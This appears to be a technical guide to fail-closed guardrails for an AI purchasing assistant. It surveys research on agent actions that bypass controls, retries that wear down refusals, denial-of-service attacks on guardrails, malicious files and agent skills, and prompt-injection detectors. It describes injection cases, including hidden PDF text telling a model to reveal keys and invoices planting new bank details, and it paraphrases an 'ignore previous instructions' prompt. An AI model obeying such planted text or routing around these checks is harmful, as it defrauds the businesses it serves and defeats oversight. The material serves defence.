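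Both positions are useful only if nothing can bypass them. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which says the system must check every attempt at access. Agents make this difficult because they can act by many routes. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) list fifteen routes in *guardscope*, including web requests, local programs and jobs handed to a scheduler to run later, and work out which ones each common type of control can check.

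A basic gateway, which inspects traffic between the agent and its tool servers, can be relied on to check only one of the fifteen routes. The permission system inside the agent's own software checks five. Five other routes bypass every control placed above the operating system's kernel, the core program through which all others reach files and the network, so combining several of those controls still leaves these five unchecked. One of them is a background process that keeps running after the tool call that started it has ended.

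A monitor in the kernel could in principle check thirteen of the fifteen routes, but it has access only to file paths and network addresses, not to the task or the tool. When Toyoda and colleagues ran a real kernel-level product against fifteen test actions, it checked seven and missed eight, including all the tool calls. Their measurements covered only four of the fifteen routes, so their findings for the other eleven rest on analysis. They also stress that "checked" means only that an action passed through a control, whose decision may still have been wrong.

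For the wholesaler, the easiest remedy is to remove routes. An assistant that handles purchasing email doesn't need to run shell commands, start background jobs or open its own network connections, and removing those routes removes the need to check them. The start-up procedure in *guardscope* is also worth copying. Before each test, the software submits an action that the policy must deny, and proceeds only when the control has refused it and recorded the refusal. This matters because a control may not be ready as soon as it starts, and a pipeline that handles requests before the control is ready is failing open.

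### How retries and streaming undo a refusal

Many agents respond to a refusal by rewording the request and trying again. This is often reasonable, since the original may have lacked a required field, but it also gives a wrong action several chances to get through. If attempts were independent, a check that misses 3.5% of malicious requests, roughly the rate at which Park and colleagues' system missed sensitive prompts, would let through at least one of three attempts about 10% of the time and at least one of twenty about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, and an agent that receives an explanation with each refusal may succeed more often than this.

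A limit on retries controls this. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guardrail explains each block to the agent, which then gets a fixed number of revisions. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) adds a final step in which the guardrail, once the retries run out, permanently blocks the tool call and sends a person the full history of the interaction and the feedback. The limit should apply to the whole task, because otherwise the agent could reset it by starting again under a new request number.

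Retrying a check once after a network error is harmless, but the software must keep any "deny" it has already received. If a pipeline sends each refused input to a second detector and accepts that detector's approval, the first detector can no longer block an input on its own. Unlimited retries also add traffic when the check is already overloaded.

Many products stream a model's output, showing each piece as it is generated, so a check on the complete answer comes after the user has read most of it. Holding back the whole answer until it has been checked solves this but makes the product feel slow. tianpan.co describes a compromise in which the guardrail checks the text in chunks and carries some of the previous chunk forward as context. Larger chunks add delay, but with smaller ones the guardrail may miss a violation that spans two chunks. With either size, some of the text can reach the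 user before the guardrail has checked the whole answer.

That may be acceptable for a draft on a buyer's screen, but not for an email to a supplier or a request to the payment system. In those cases, the software can wait for the complete text or request and check it before sending it. The delay matters little because nobody is watching the words appear.

### A task stopped halfway

A fail-closed check may stop a task after some of its steps have already taken effect. The agent's software should at least ensure that nothing more happens after the stop, but Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that it often doesn't. Khan tested six open-source frameworks, the libraries companies use to build agents, on small scripted tasks. The tasks ran without a language model, so any failure came from the framework.

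Five of the six frameworks can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, the pause held back the action that needed approval but not other actions in the same step. Suppose the wholesaler's assistant proposes a payment and, in the same step, an email telling the supplier that payment is on its way. The payment waits for the manager's approval, but the email goes out even if the manager then rejects the payment. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, LangGraph, all 577 actions that shared a step with the pause went ahead.

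Khan also found frameworks that performed an action twice when a task resumed, and others in which an action completed after the framework had reported the task as cancelled or timed out. Some frameworks avoided some of these faults, which suggests that the faults are avoidable.

How often this matters in practice is less clear. In 215 of 1,200 runs with live models on unmodified frameworks, an action went through during a pause. The fault did not appear on more natural customer service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time. However, Khan demonstrated that a prompt injection could still induce the dangerous combination.

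Khan's fix is SoundGate, a gate outside the framework that every action with an external effect must pass through. It holds an action until someone approves or rejects it, cancels it if rejected, prevents the same action from running twice, and blocks late actions from a cancelled task. It stopped every violation that Khan had measured and added about one millisecond to each write. As with any such gate, this result depends on complete mediation, because an action that bypasses SoundGate gets none of these protections.

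How to handle the steps completed before the stop depends on whether they can be reversed. The pipeline can automatically delete a draft reply or restore the old value of an order field, but it can at best follow a sent email with a correction. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rollback mechanisms that return an agent to a known good version, but these don't retrieve anything the agent has sent. A sensible design therefore completes all its checks before the first irreversible step and puts that step as late in the task as possible.

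The remaining work goes into a queue. When the check recovers, the pipeline should examine each item again instead of resuming where it stopped, since the order may have changed and earlier approvals may have expired. Items that still get no usable answer go to a person. Khan says SoundGate guarantees only that held actions don't happen, not that anyone will decide on them. If the queue has no named owner and deadline, a temporary hold can become permanent, leaving the supplier who wrote about a contaminated batch without a reply.

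### What failing closed costs in availability

If a pipeline can't run without its check, it runs only when both the check and the model are up. Suppose the check is available 99.5% of the time and the model 99.9%, and that their outages are independent:

0.995 × 0.999 = 0.994005, or about 99.4%

A 30-day month has 720 hours, so the pipeline is down for 720 × 0.005995, or about 4.3 hours. The model on its own would be down for about 43 minutes. If the pipeline also requires a second, different check with the same reliability as the first, availability falls to about 98.9% and downtime rises to 7.9 hours.

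If the pipeline fails open instead, the service stays available 99.9% of the time, but the check is down 0.5% of the time, so about 5,000 of a million requests spread evenly over the month go through unscreened. That may seem tolerable if attacks are rare and arrive at random. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, the million contains 100 attacks, and an average of only 0.5 would arrive while the check is down. By comparison, a detector that catches 95% of attacks would miss about five of the 100 while working normally.

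The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that requests and attacks are spread evenly over time. Checks tend to fail when traffic is heavy, so an outage affects more requests than its length suggests. An attacker who can cause an overload can also send the malicious invoice during it, and the chance that the invoice goes unscreened is then close to 100%, whatever the monthly average.

Redundancy reduces the downtime caused by failing closed. With two independent copies of the same check, either of which is sufficient, both are down 0.0025% of the time, and the pipeline's monthly downtime falls from 4.3 hours to about 44 minutes. Copies that share a supplier, a quota or a faulty update will not fail independently, so the real gain is smaller.

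Timeouts cause stoppages that the outage figures don't include. Half of the replies from Park and colleagues' judge arrived within 0.67 seconds and 95% within 2.4 seconds, so a 2.4-second timeout would block one prompt in twenty for slowness alone. If an agent's task included twenty such checks and delays were independent, only about 36% of tasks would finish without a late reply. A fail-closed design has to allow for the slowest replies, which can justify a timeout well above the typical reply time, such as the ten-second default in *PolicyGuard*. tianpan.co recommends running independent checks in parallel so that the pipeline waits only for the slowest one.

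### Denial of service through the guardrail

An attacker can shut down a fail-closed pipeline by overloading its check. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions "sponge" attacks, which exhaust a system's computing power, memory or calls to outside services. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that a version of this attack works on guardrails built on language models. They planted text in content that an agent would read, which made the guardrail generate far more analysis than usual before reaching a verdict.

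In one of their experiments, a web agent attempted ten shopping tasks on a test site, to compare allowing and blocking actions when the guardrail timed out. Normally the guardrail took 1.3 seconds per step and the agent completed five tasks. Under attack, with a 30-second timeout that defaulted to "allow", the agent completed six, but it also filled in payment details and submitted a transaction that the guardrail had not reviewed. With a timeout that defaulted to "block", the guardrail stopped 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed only three tasks. Judged only by completed tasks, the fail-open system would have appeared to work better under attack than it normally did.

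The damage can spread when several agents share one guardrail. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a single poisoned item cut the whole system's throughput by 23.3% and kept other agents waiting for about two minutes. More capable guardrail models didn't help, and some produced even longer analyses.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins under any fixed timeout policy. That is true if the attacker is equally happy for an action to be blocked or to go through unreviewed, but the victim usually cares which happens. An unreviewed payment may be impossible to recover, whereas a blocked purchase can go through later. The objection is strongest when the attacker wants to cause an interruption, for example at a retailer on its busiest day.

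The attack also depends on a check that generates text at length, so it can't prolong a fixed rule that compares an account number with a list. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) cites a median delay of 53 milliseconds for the Open Agent Passport, a rule-based system for authorising tool calls. The wholesaler could screen email with a language model and still use a fixed rule as the final check before payment. A flood of troublesome emails would then slow the screening without disabling the payment check.

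Limits on each item and each sender contain much of the remaining damage. The pipeline can quarantine an invoice that times out twice and go on to the next. It should also restrict each sender to a small share of the guardrail's capacity. An attacker with many addresses can get around the sender limit, so the wholesaler still needs a way to process urgent orders by hand.

Attackers can also cause a denial of service by making a safety check refuse legitimate requests. According to tianpan.co, researchers found short pieces of text that made Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, block more than 97% of the requests that contained them. The classifier was still responding, so neither a longer timeout nor a second copy would have helped. Operators can watch for a sudden rise in the block rate and have a person look for what the blocked requests have in common.

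### Deciding action by action what may continue

A pipeline can follow the May 2026 guidance to both stop when uncertain and degrade gracefully if its designers choose a response for each action instead of one for the whole system. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and designers can use the same classification to decide what continues during an outage. The pipeline may keep reading data with reduced function, but it must stop sending, paying and deleting.

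| The wholesaler's assistant | While the check is unavailable |
|---|---|
| Look up an order for a buyer | Continues, with the buyer's own permissions |
| Summarise emails that the check has already cleared | Continues, with a notice that newer emails are missing |
| Read a new supplier email | Waits; staff can read it in their usual mail program |
| Draft a reply from cleared material | Continues, but only as a draft |
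| Send an email or query an outside service | Stops |
| Propose or make a payment | Stops |
| Change or delete a record | Stops |
| Alert the purchasing manager | Continues, with fixed wording and a fixed recipient |

New emails wait because a language model can be manipulated by what it reads. If the assistant reads an unscreened invoice during an outage, the planted sentence may still be in its context or memory after the check has recovered. Some organisations will still want the assistant to read new material, perhaps because a backlog would be worse. They can allow this if the session loses the ability to send, pay or change anything until the check has examined what the assistant read. The AWS and SANS specialists whose guidance Pogorelec reports warn against letting one agent combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside.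 Removing the last of these makes reading during an outage safer.

A simpler fallback check, such as a keyword filter or a smaller detector, can also let the system keep reading when the main check is unavailable. It shouldn't authorise payments, because an attacker could then disable the main check and have to get past only the weaker one.

In hospitals and industrial plants, an AI system that refuses to act can injure someone, so it needs a safer response to failure than just stopping. In guidance on AI in systems that control physical processes, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate ask operators to let the AI "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". The AI component hands over to conventional automation or manual control, and the pump or turbine keeps running. This reduces the danger only if the older controls still work and staff still know how to use them, and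 the agencies warn that reliance on AI can erode those skills. They also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such settings.

Chepuri and Srivastava handle the problem by authorising a small set of actions in advance. A robot whose authorisation gate is unavailable may stop moving, stop applying a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or call for help. Each action is allowed only under narrow conditions, because an attacker may also want to trigger it. In their example, a hospital robot must bring medicine to a nurse station by 14:30. If the gate fails on the way, the robot can stop and call someone, but it can't choose another destination. The medicine will be late unless a person comes to fetch it, so the hospital has to include that person in the design.

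False alarms are a slower threat, because they give people a reason to get rid of the check. tianpan.co reports false positive rates on public benchmarks from well under 1% to over 25%, depending on the material. If the wholesaler receives 400 harmless emails a day, a 3% rate means 12 are wrongly held, and at two minutes each a buyer can clear them in under half an hour. A 25% rate means 100 held emails and more than three hours of work. Somebody will then ask the IT department to switch the check off, which would leave the wholesaler with less protection than a guardrail that fails open.

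Staff need a quick way to release a single email, so that they don't have to turn off the whole check to get their work done. A released email should still not authorise a payment. Any wider override should name the person who ordered it and expire automatically, preferably the same day. The wholesaler should count holds caused by outages separately from those caused by the detector's verdicts, because extra capacity will reduce only the outage holds.

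## Screening incoming files for malware

A malware scanner protects the wholesaler only if it examines an attachment before anything else opens it, because a malicious file can compromise the parser during extraction. Thumbnail generators and search indexers also open files, so they must run after the scan.

The scanner has to open a file to examine it, so a malicious file can attack the scanner as it can the parser. Everfox, a company that sells file-screening products, warns that an attacker could exploit a flaw in a PDF checker to take control of it. The screening software should therefore run on an isolated machine that holds no company passwords, has no route to the internal network and starts afresh for each file.

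### The invoice's route through quarantine

When the packaging supplier's email arrives, the mail system puts the attached invoice in quarantine, where neither the model nor its tools can reach it. It also records the file's hash, a short code computed from its exact contents. Every scan verdict applies to that hash, so a file that someone swaps or edits after the scan has no verdict.

The screening software then identifies the file's type from its contents, because the sender chooses the name and can call a program "invoice.pdf". A purchasing inbox needs only a few types, such as PDFs, spreadsheets and images, so the software can reject everything else. *AD 0480 Input Validation Introduction*, a page for developers at CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, recommends this approach for input in general. GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, recommends that government gateways block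 all executables and active content, meaning content that runs code.

Some files are valid in two formats at once, which makes "the true type" hard to establish. Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Where the Polyglots Are*, found 15 real attacks that used such files. They also cite a 2020 test in which four commercial security products missed all 199 malicious files that were both a picture and a Java program. They suspect, but can't prove, that the products recognised the picture and never examined the program. When they tested five common identification tools on their own collection, none scored above 84% at naming all of a file's formats, on a measure that counts both missed and wrong formats. If the software finds two formats in the supplier's invoice, it should hold the file.

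The software needs size and nesting limits before it unpacks an archive, because a small archive can expand until it fills the disk, and archives can contain other archives. The wholesaler might accept attachments of up to 25 MB that unpack to no more than 200 MB, with at most three layers. The software has to track the total size and nesting depth as it unpacks, since an archive's recorded size may be false. It then runs the type check on each extracted file.

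Next, a signature scan compares the file with known malware. It is quick and precise, but it can't detect malware that nobody has catalogued. A heuristic scan looks for suspicious features, such as a document that tries to start another program. It can catch some new malware but also raises more false alarms. GCSB recommends scanning all content with several different engines, which helps when one vendor adds a signature before another.

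If the heuristics give a warning or the sender is new, the wholesaler can open the file in a sandbox, a disposable computer on which software records what the file does. This can expose malware that has no signature, but only if the malware acts while the sandbox is recording, so a run that finds nothing is weak evidence that a file is safe. The best figures come from agent skills, add-on packages for AI agents. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, ran 4,287 suspicious skills in a sandbox for up to 60 seconds per run and confirmed 157 as malicious. They then reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed skills by hand. In 93.2% of these, they found code whose trigger had not fired within the time limit, and 1.9% were real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If the 1.9% rate held for all 4,130 unconfirmed skills, the sandbox missed nearly 80 attacks, about half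 as many as it caught.

### Rebuilding a clean copy

Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) rebuilds each file without trying to determine whether it is malicious. The software extracts a description of the content, such as the words, table cells and pictures, discards the original and builds a new file from the description. Anything the description leaves out, including macros, scripts and embedded programs, doesn't reach the new file. Everfox advertises this as a defence even against unknown attacks. The claim is reasonable for code hidden in parts of the file that the software drops, but the extractor still has to read a potentially malicious original, so it needs the same isolation as the scanner.

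Koch and colleagues built a tool that rebuilds images and tested it on a random subset of their dual-format files. It removed the hidden content from all of them. Images are simpler than PDFs or spreadsheets, so this result doesn't show that a commercial product would do as well on invoices.

Rebuilding a file can make it less useful to people, because a spreadsheet may lose its macros and a signed PDF its valid digital signature. The wholesaler should check the signature and store the result before rebuilding the file. The assistant loses much less, since it needs only the text and layout. GCSB goes further and recommends that agencies convert imported data into a different format before it enters the network. An AI pipeline could do this by turning each invoice page into a plain image and extracting the text from it.

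The pipeline waits until then to parse the clean copy, add it to the search index or show it to the model. If accounting rules require keeping the original, it can stay in quarantine, where staff can retrieve it but the assistant can't.

### Model files that run code when loaded

The wholesaler may also download a model, such as an open detector to screen its email. A model file consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine the model's output, but it can also contain malicious code. Many models come in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python executes them when it loads the file. Those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, including ones that run system commands, so a malicious file can steal passwords before the model has processed any text.

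Safer formats remove this ability. SafeTensors, which the model-sharing site Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the weights, and GGUF restricts a file to a fixed set of data fields. Even so, *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face's popular repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second figure suggests that newer projects use pickle less, but it doesn't measure how many older repositories still contain pickle files.

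Hugging Face scans pickle files, but of the 9,544 that Qin and colleagues identified, 685 had no valid scan result. Another 21 were labeled "unsafe", but all proved harmless on manual inspection. Qin and colleagues then compared three existing scanners with their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

| Scanner | Files analysed, of 1,051 | Harmless files wrongly flagged | Malicious files missed |
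|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

The two error rates cover only the files that each scanner managed to analyse, which makes scanners that often failed to produce a result look more accurate than they were. ModelScan wrongly passed seven malicious files, and its 8.4% error rate implies that it analysed only 83 of the 92. A pipeline that treats "no result" as clean would have admitted the other nine as well, for a total of 16, or 17% of the malicious files, about twice the rate in the table. PickleScan's perfect score also leaves out files, because all three older scanners failed on seven files designed to exploit differences between how a scanner and an AI framework open a model.

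DITTO works out what a file's instructions would do without executing them, then asks a language model whether that is consistent with loading a model. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the other scanners. Its results are impressive, but the same team built the scanner and the test, and the results depend heavily on which language model is used. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no errors with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An attacker could also put text in the file to influence the model's answer. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary trial, but that is too little evidence to rely on.

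A restricted loader applies a fail-safe default instead. It permits only the functions on an approved list and refuses to load a file that calls anything else. PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues built, derives a separate list for each AI software library from the library's source code. In their test, it refused all 84 models labelled malicious and loaded 79.8% of the 252 labelled harmless. Qin and colleagues later found that one of the 84 was harmless, so the labels in these collections need checking too. PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework in this area, has had a restricted loader on by default since late 2024. But 15.4% of the pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled contained a model it would refuse, and some libraries switch it off so that their models load.

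For a company that needs one or two models, the best rule is to accept only SafeTensors or GGUF files and refuse pickle. The rule doesn't cover scripts that come with the weights, which need screening as software, or harmful behaviour trained into the model, which no file scanner can detect.

### Packages and agent skills

Software packages can run code as soon as someone installs them, so they need screening before installation. The wholesaler should also pin the exact version and hash of each package it approves. In their 2025 data security sheet, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend checking the hashes of datasets on download and discarding any that fail. The same check works for packages and skills.

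Without it, the company may install something other than what it scanned. Some skill marketplaces only link to files stored elsewhere. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Matters* that 121 listed skills pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose addresses an attacker could have taken over. The researchers registered the account names to prevent this.

A skill is harder to screen than a package because it combines scripts with written instructions that the agent follows, often with all of the user's permissions. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. One was VirusTotal, a Google service that runs files through many antivirus engines. It caught 21.6% of the malicious skills overall, but 87.9% of the 703 collected from real marketplaces. Two accounts had uploaded 81% of those 703,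 and most delivered conventional malware, which antivirus engines are good at recognising. VirusTotal caught only 9.1% of the 33 marketplace skills that stole credentials directly.

Neither overall figure predicts how well VirusTotal would protect the wholesaler. The higher one mainly reflects a few large campaigns, while the lower one comes from a mostly AI-generated collection designed to cover many kinds of attack.

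The test also understates VirusTotal's false alarms, which numbered only four in 4,000 harmless skills. Those skills came from ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, and had already passed ClawHub's own screening, which uses VirusTotal, according to Holzbauer and colleagues. They report that VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills for which they had its results. Sentry's scanner with a language model was the most sensitive practical option in the test. It caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 937 harmless ones, nearly a quarter.

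### Where the count of 824 malicious skills comes from

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, sent NIST a public comment in March 2026. The comment, *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), states that the security firm Koi found 824 malicious skills among about 10,700 on ClawHub. Its footnote cites Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), a blog post from 1 February whose title gives the number as 341.

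The original audit classified 341 of the 2,857 skills then on the marketplace as malicious, or 11.9%. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, carried it out with an AI agent and validated each finding. They attributed 335 of the 341 to one campaign. Koi published the names of all 341, so other researchers could check them, but the post doesn't give the criteria for calling a skill malicious.

The figure of 824 comes from an update Koi added on 16 February, after it had kept scanning while the marketplace grew to more than 10,700 skills. The count had more than doubled, but the share of skills flagged had fallen to about 7.7%. Koi doesn't say in the update whether a person validated the 483 additional finds, and it added the new indicators to its own checking tool instead of listing the skills in the post.

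The public comment also describes the danger more strongly than Koi does. It says that the skills secretly opened backdoors and that anyone who downloaded them was compromised. Koi put only two of the original 341 skills in its "hidden backdoor" category. In the main campaign, the skill's documentation told the user to install another program, which was the malware. Downloading the skill was therefore not enough to compromise a user, although an agent that follows written instructions may well install the malware.

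Other counts vary widely. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports that Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the early OpenClaw skills it analysed. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 cases among 98,380 skills on two other registries, a rate of 0.16%. They applied a much stricter standard, requiring suspicious behaviour in a sandbox and agreement between two reviewers, and they call the result a lower bound. Counts also depend on the definition used. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, another 2026 survey, confirmed 131 malicious skills but classed only 82 as "hidden", meaning that they had a harmless cover story and a covert payload.

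Automated flags are a poor substitute for any of these counts. When Holzbauer and colleagues ran five scanners on 27,111 skills, at least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five agreed on only 33. They then used automated scoring to examine 2,887 flagged cases alongside the software projects they belonged to, and only 15 still looked suspicious. That check excluded ClawHub, so it can't confirm or refute Koi's number. Whatever the true rate, the wholesaler can block skills by default, have someone read the instructions and scripts of any it wants, and install only from its own stored copy.

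### Documents already in the index

An invoice can pass every scan on Monday but match a malware signature added on Thursday. By then, the pipeline may have put the invoice's text into a retrieval index, which the assistant searches for documents. The extracted text can't infect anything, but a buyer may still open the original through a link in the index, and the machine that parsed the file may have been compromised since Monday.

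The pipeline should therefore keep each original's hash, along with the date and signature version of its last scan, and rescan stored originals when signatures change. If a scan finds malware, the software moves the original back into quarantine and withdraws every passage that came from it. Someone then checks the machine that ran the parser and any tasks that used the document. Koi's tool similarly checks installed skills against newer findings.

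### When the scanner cannot give an answer

Password-protected archives are the most awkward files to screen in business email, because suppliers use them for legitimate privacy reasons and attackers use them to prevent scanning. Koi found such archives in the ClawHub campaign, where the instructions included the password.

| Case | What a fail-closed system does |
|---|---|
| Encrypted file or archive | Holds it; staff obtain the password through a known contact, and the software unlocks it inside quarantine and restarts the checks |
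| File above the size limit | Holds the whole file for a slower scan with a higher limit |
| Archive that exceeds the nesting or expansion limit | Stops unpacking, deletes the extracted files and holds the archive |
| Unknown type, or two types at once | Refuses it and asks the supplier for a standard PDF |
| Damaged file that the scanner can't read | Holds it, because a more tolerant parser might still open it |
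| Scanner offline or signatures out of date | Queues the file until a current scan succeeds |
| Sandbox run that crashes or times out | Holds the file for a person to examine |
| Failed rebuild | Holds the file and never substitutes the original |
| Model file without a valid scan result | Doesn't load it; staff look for a version in a safer format |
| Package or skill with a changed hash | Blocks installation and screens it as new |
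| Indexed document whose original is missing | Withdraws the text until someone supplies a fresh copy to scan |

The files in Qin and colleagues' test ranged from 42 bytes to 31.7 GB, so a scanner that skips files above a size limit set for invoices would skip many models. The wholesaler needs a separate route for models, with its own limits.

The table doesn't include new malware because the scanner usually marks it as clean. Rebuilding the file may still remove the malware, and isolating the parser limits the damage if it doesn't.

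A file that passes a malware scan can still contain malicious instructions in its text, and the rebuilding software will copy the planted sentence about a new bank account into the new file. In the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues studied, 84.2% of the vulnerabilities they labelled were in the written instruction file and only 8.5% were in executable code. The extracted text therefore needs a separate check before it reaches the model.

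## How detectors of injected instructions work

A detector can only label the text it receives, and the model may receive more. The pipeline therefore has to give the detector exactly the text that will reach the model.

### Preparing the text

An invoice can contain text a buyer never sees, such as white words on a white background, comments, or document properties. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes a PDF with invisible text near the end that tells a summarising model to reveal private keys. David C describes a job applicant who hides an instruction to approve the application in a CV. Some words exist only as pixels in a scanned page or a logo, so the pipeline needs optical character recognition (OCR) to turn them into text.

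If the wholesaler converts each invoice page to an image and extracts the text with optical character recognition (OCR), most hidden text and all document properties disappear. The pipeline must then give the model only the OCR text, because an assistant that opens the original PDF can read hidden words that the detector never checked. A model that accepts images directly needs a detector that also accepts images. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* says, for example, that when Claude operates a computer, Anthropic runs extra classifiers on the screenshots, which steer the model to ask the user before it acts.

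Software next normalises the characters, converting variants of a word to one standard form. Otherwise, a search for the ordinary spelling would miss a word written with extra spaces, invisible characters or look-alike letters from another alphabet. Some detectors do part of this themselves. For example, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has a modified tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) to resist inserted spaces and fragmented words.

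Small detectors accept little text at once, so long documents have to be split. Prompt Guard 2 takes 512 tokens, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* recommends cutting longer inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel. The segments should overlap so that a malicious sentence cut off at the end of one appears whole in the next. An overlap of 128 tokens ensures this for any passage of up to 128 tokens. Each segment then starts 384 tokens after the previous one, so a 2,000-token invoice makes five segments. An instruction spread over several pages still escapes detection, since no single segment contains all of it.

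Splitting a document also makes false alarms more likely. If each harmless piece had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the five-piece invoice would have a 5% chance of at least one flag. A 20,000-token contract, split into 52 pieces, would have a 41% chance. The true figures would be lower because neighbouring pieces resemble each other, but the wholesaler should still measure false alarms per document, not per piece.

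Each piece also needs a label that records where it came from:

```
{
  "source":    "attachment to inbound email",
  "sender":    "accounts@packaging-supplier.example",
  "extracted": "OCR, page 1",
  "piece":     "2 of 5",
  "text":      "Please update our bank details ..."
}
```

Ordinary software has to label the source of each text based on how it arrived, because anyone can type "from the purchasing manager" into an invoice. The pipeline can then apply a stricter threshold to strangers' email than to the company's own price list, and later trace a bad payment to the page that prompted it.

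The label can also help the assistant. Anthropic advises developers to tell Claude what the content is and who sent it, and to deliver third-party text only in tool results, because it trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions there. It also recommends putting the text in a JSON field, as above. JSON marks any quotation mark inside the field as part of the text, so a supplier can't end the field early by typing one. Software that parses JSON enforces that boundary, but the model receives the whole record as tokens and may still follow an instruction inside the field.

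### What each family takes in and gives out

| Family | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Text | Search for listed phrases or character patterns | Match or no match |
| Small trained classifier | A short piece of text | One pass through a network trained on labelled examples | A score |
| Language model as judge | Text, criteria and perhaps the conversation | Text generation, sometimes with written reasoning | A verdict or scores |
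| Activation detector | Numbers from inside the assistant's own model | Usually a weighted sum | A score |
| Action check | The user's request and the proposed action | A comparison, usually by a language model | Allow or block |

### Pattern rules and small classifiers

Pattern rules are the simplest detectors. A developer writes a regular expression, a compact description of a string of characters, and the software searches for text that matches. These searches need no AI model, and anyone can see afterwards why a rule fired. LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source guardrail framework, has a scanner for such rules. The paper *LlamaFirewall* recommends it for known attack signatures, secrets and unwanted phrases.

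Pattern-matching filters are good at detecting secrets with a fixed format, such as access keys, but much worse at detecting malicious requests. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

A trained classifier can recognise attack wording that is not on any list. Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), a tiny fraction of the number in an assistant's model. Meta trained it on harmless web text, ordinary prompts, known attacks, synthetic injections and attacks from its own testing. The training also penalised extreme confidence on harmless text, which reduced false alarms on unfamiliar material. In Meta's documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, while a request to ignore previous instructions and explain something unsafe scores 1.000. The documentation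 still listed version 2 as current in August 2026, and the LlamaFirewall package that includes it is at version 1.0.3.

Screening one 512-token piece takes 92.4 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre chip. A 22-million-parameter version takes 19.3 milliseconds, but it has no multilingual pretraining and is weaker outside English. Groq's *Prompt Guard 2 86M* lists hosted use at $0.04 per million tokens. If the wholesaler's 400 daily emails averaged 2,000 tokens each, screening them would cost about four cents a day, including the overlaps between pieces.

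The limits of Prompt Guard 2 come mostly from what Meta chose to detect. The model labels text malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt would work. The first version had a separate "injection" label for text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. A polite request to use a new bank account doesn't explicitly try to override earlier instructions, so it is largely outside the detector's scope. Meta's coverage table lists such attacks, which redirect an agent without typical attack phrases, under a different LlamaFirewall component.

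### A second language model as judge

A language model can apply criteria written in ordinary language and take context into account. Anthropic recommends passing each tool's raw output to a small model such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and releasing it to the assistant only if the small model reports no injection attempt.

Other products use scores. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* describes a judge that scores content against several criteria and blocks the request if a score falls below a pass threshold. A high score is good here but signals an attack in Prompt Guard, so a team that combines the two has to account for the difference. The judge that runs before the model evaluates user messages, so a company using it would need to find out which check, if any, covers a supplier's email that arrives as a tool result.

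*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that a judge takes on the order of a second per item. That delay hardly matters for one invoice, but an agent that makes 50 tool calls would wait almost a minute. The judge also has to process the attacker's text, so the same sentence that misleads the assistant may also mislead the judge. A fixed output format ensures that the software can read the verdict but doesn't make the verdict more accurate.

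### Reading the model's activations

A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The model computes them anyway, so a detector that uses them adds little work. The commonest type is a linear probe, which computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the list of activations at one point in the text and *w* is a list of learned weights. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds the results and a constant *b*. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Kale and Vishwanath take *h* from the last token before the agent starts its reply, so the score is ready before the agent acts.

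Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that running a probe on all traffic, with a stronger classifier for suspicious exchanges, added about 1% to computing costs. That system detects jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get past a model's safety training, but the same approach would also keep costs low for detecting injections. The drawback is that the wholesaler could build a probe only for a model it runs itself. For a hosted assistant, it depends on the vendor to build one.

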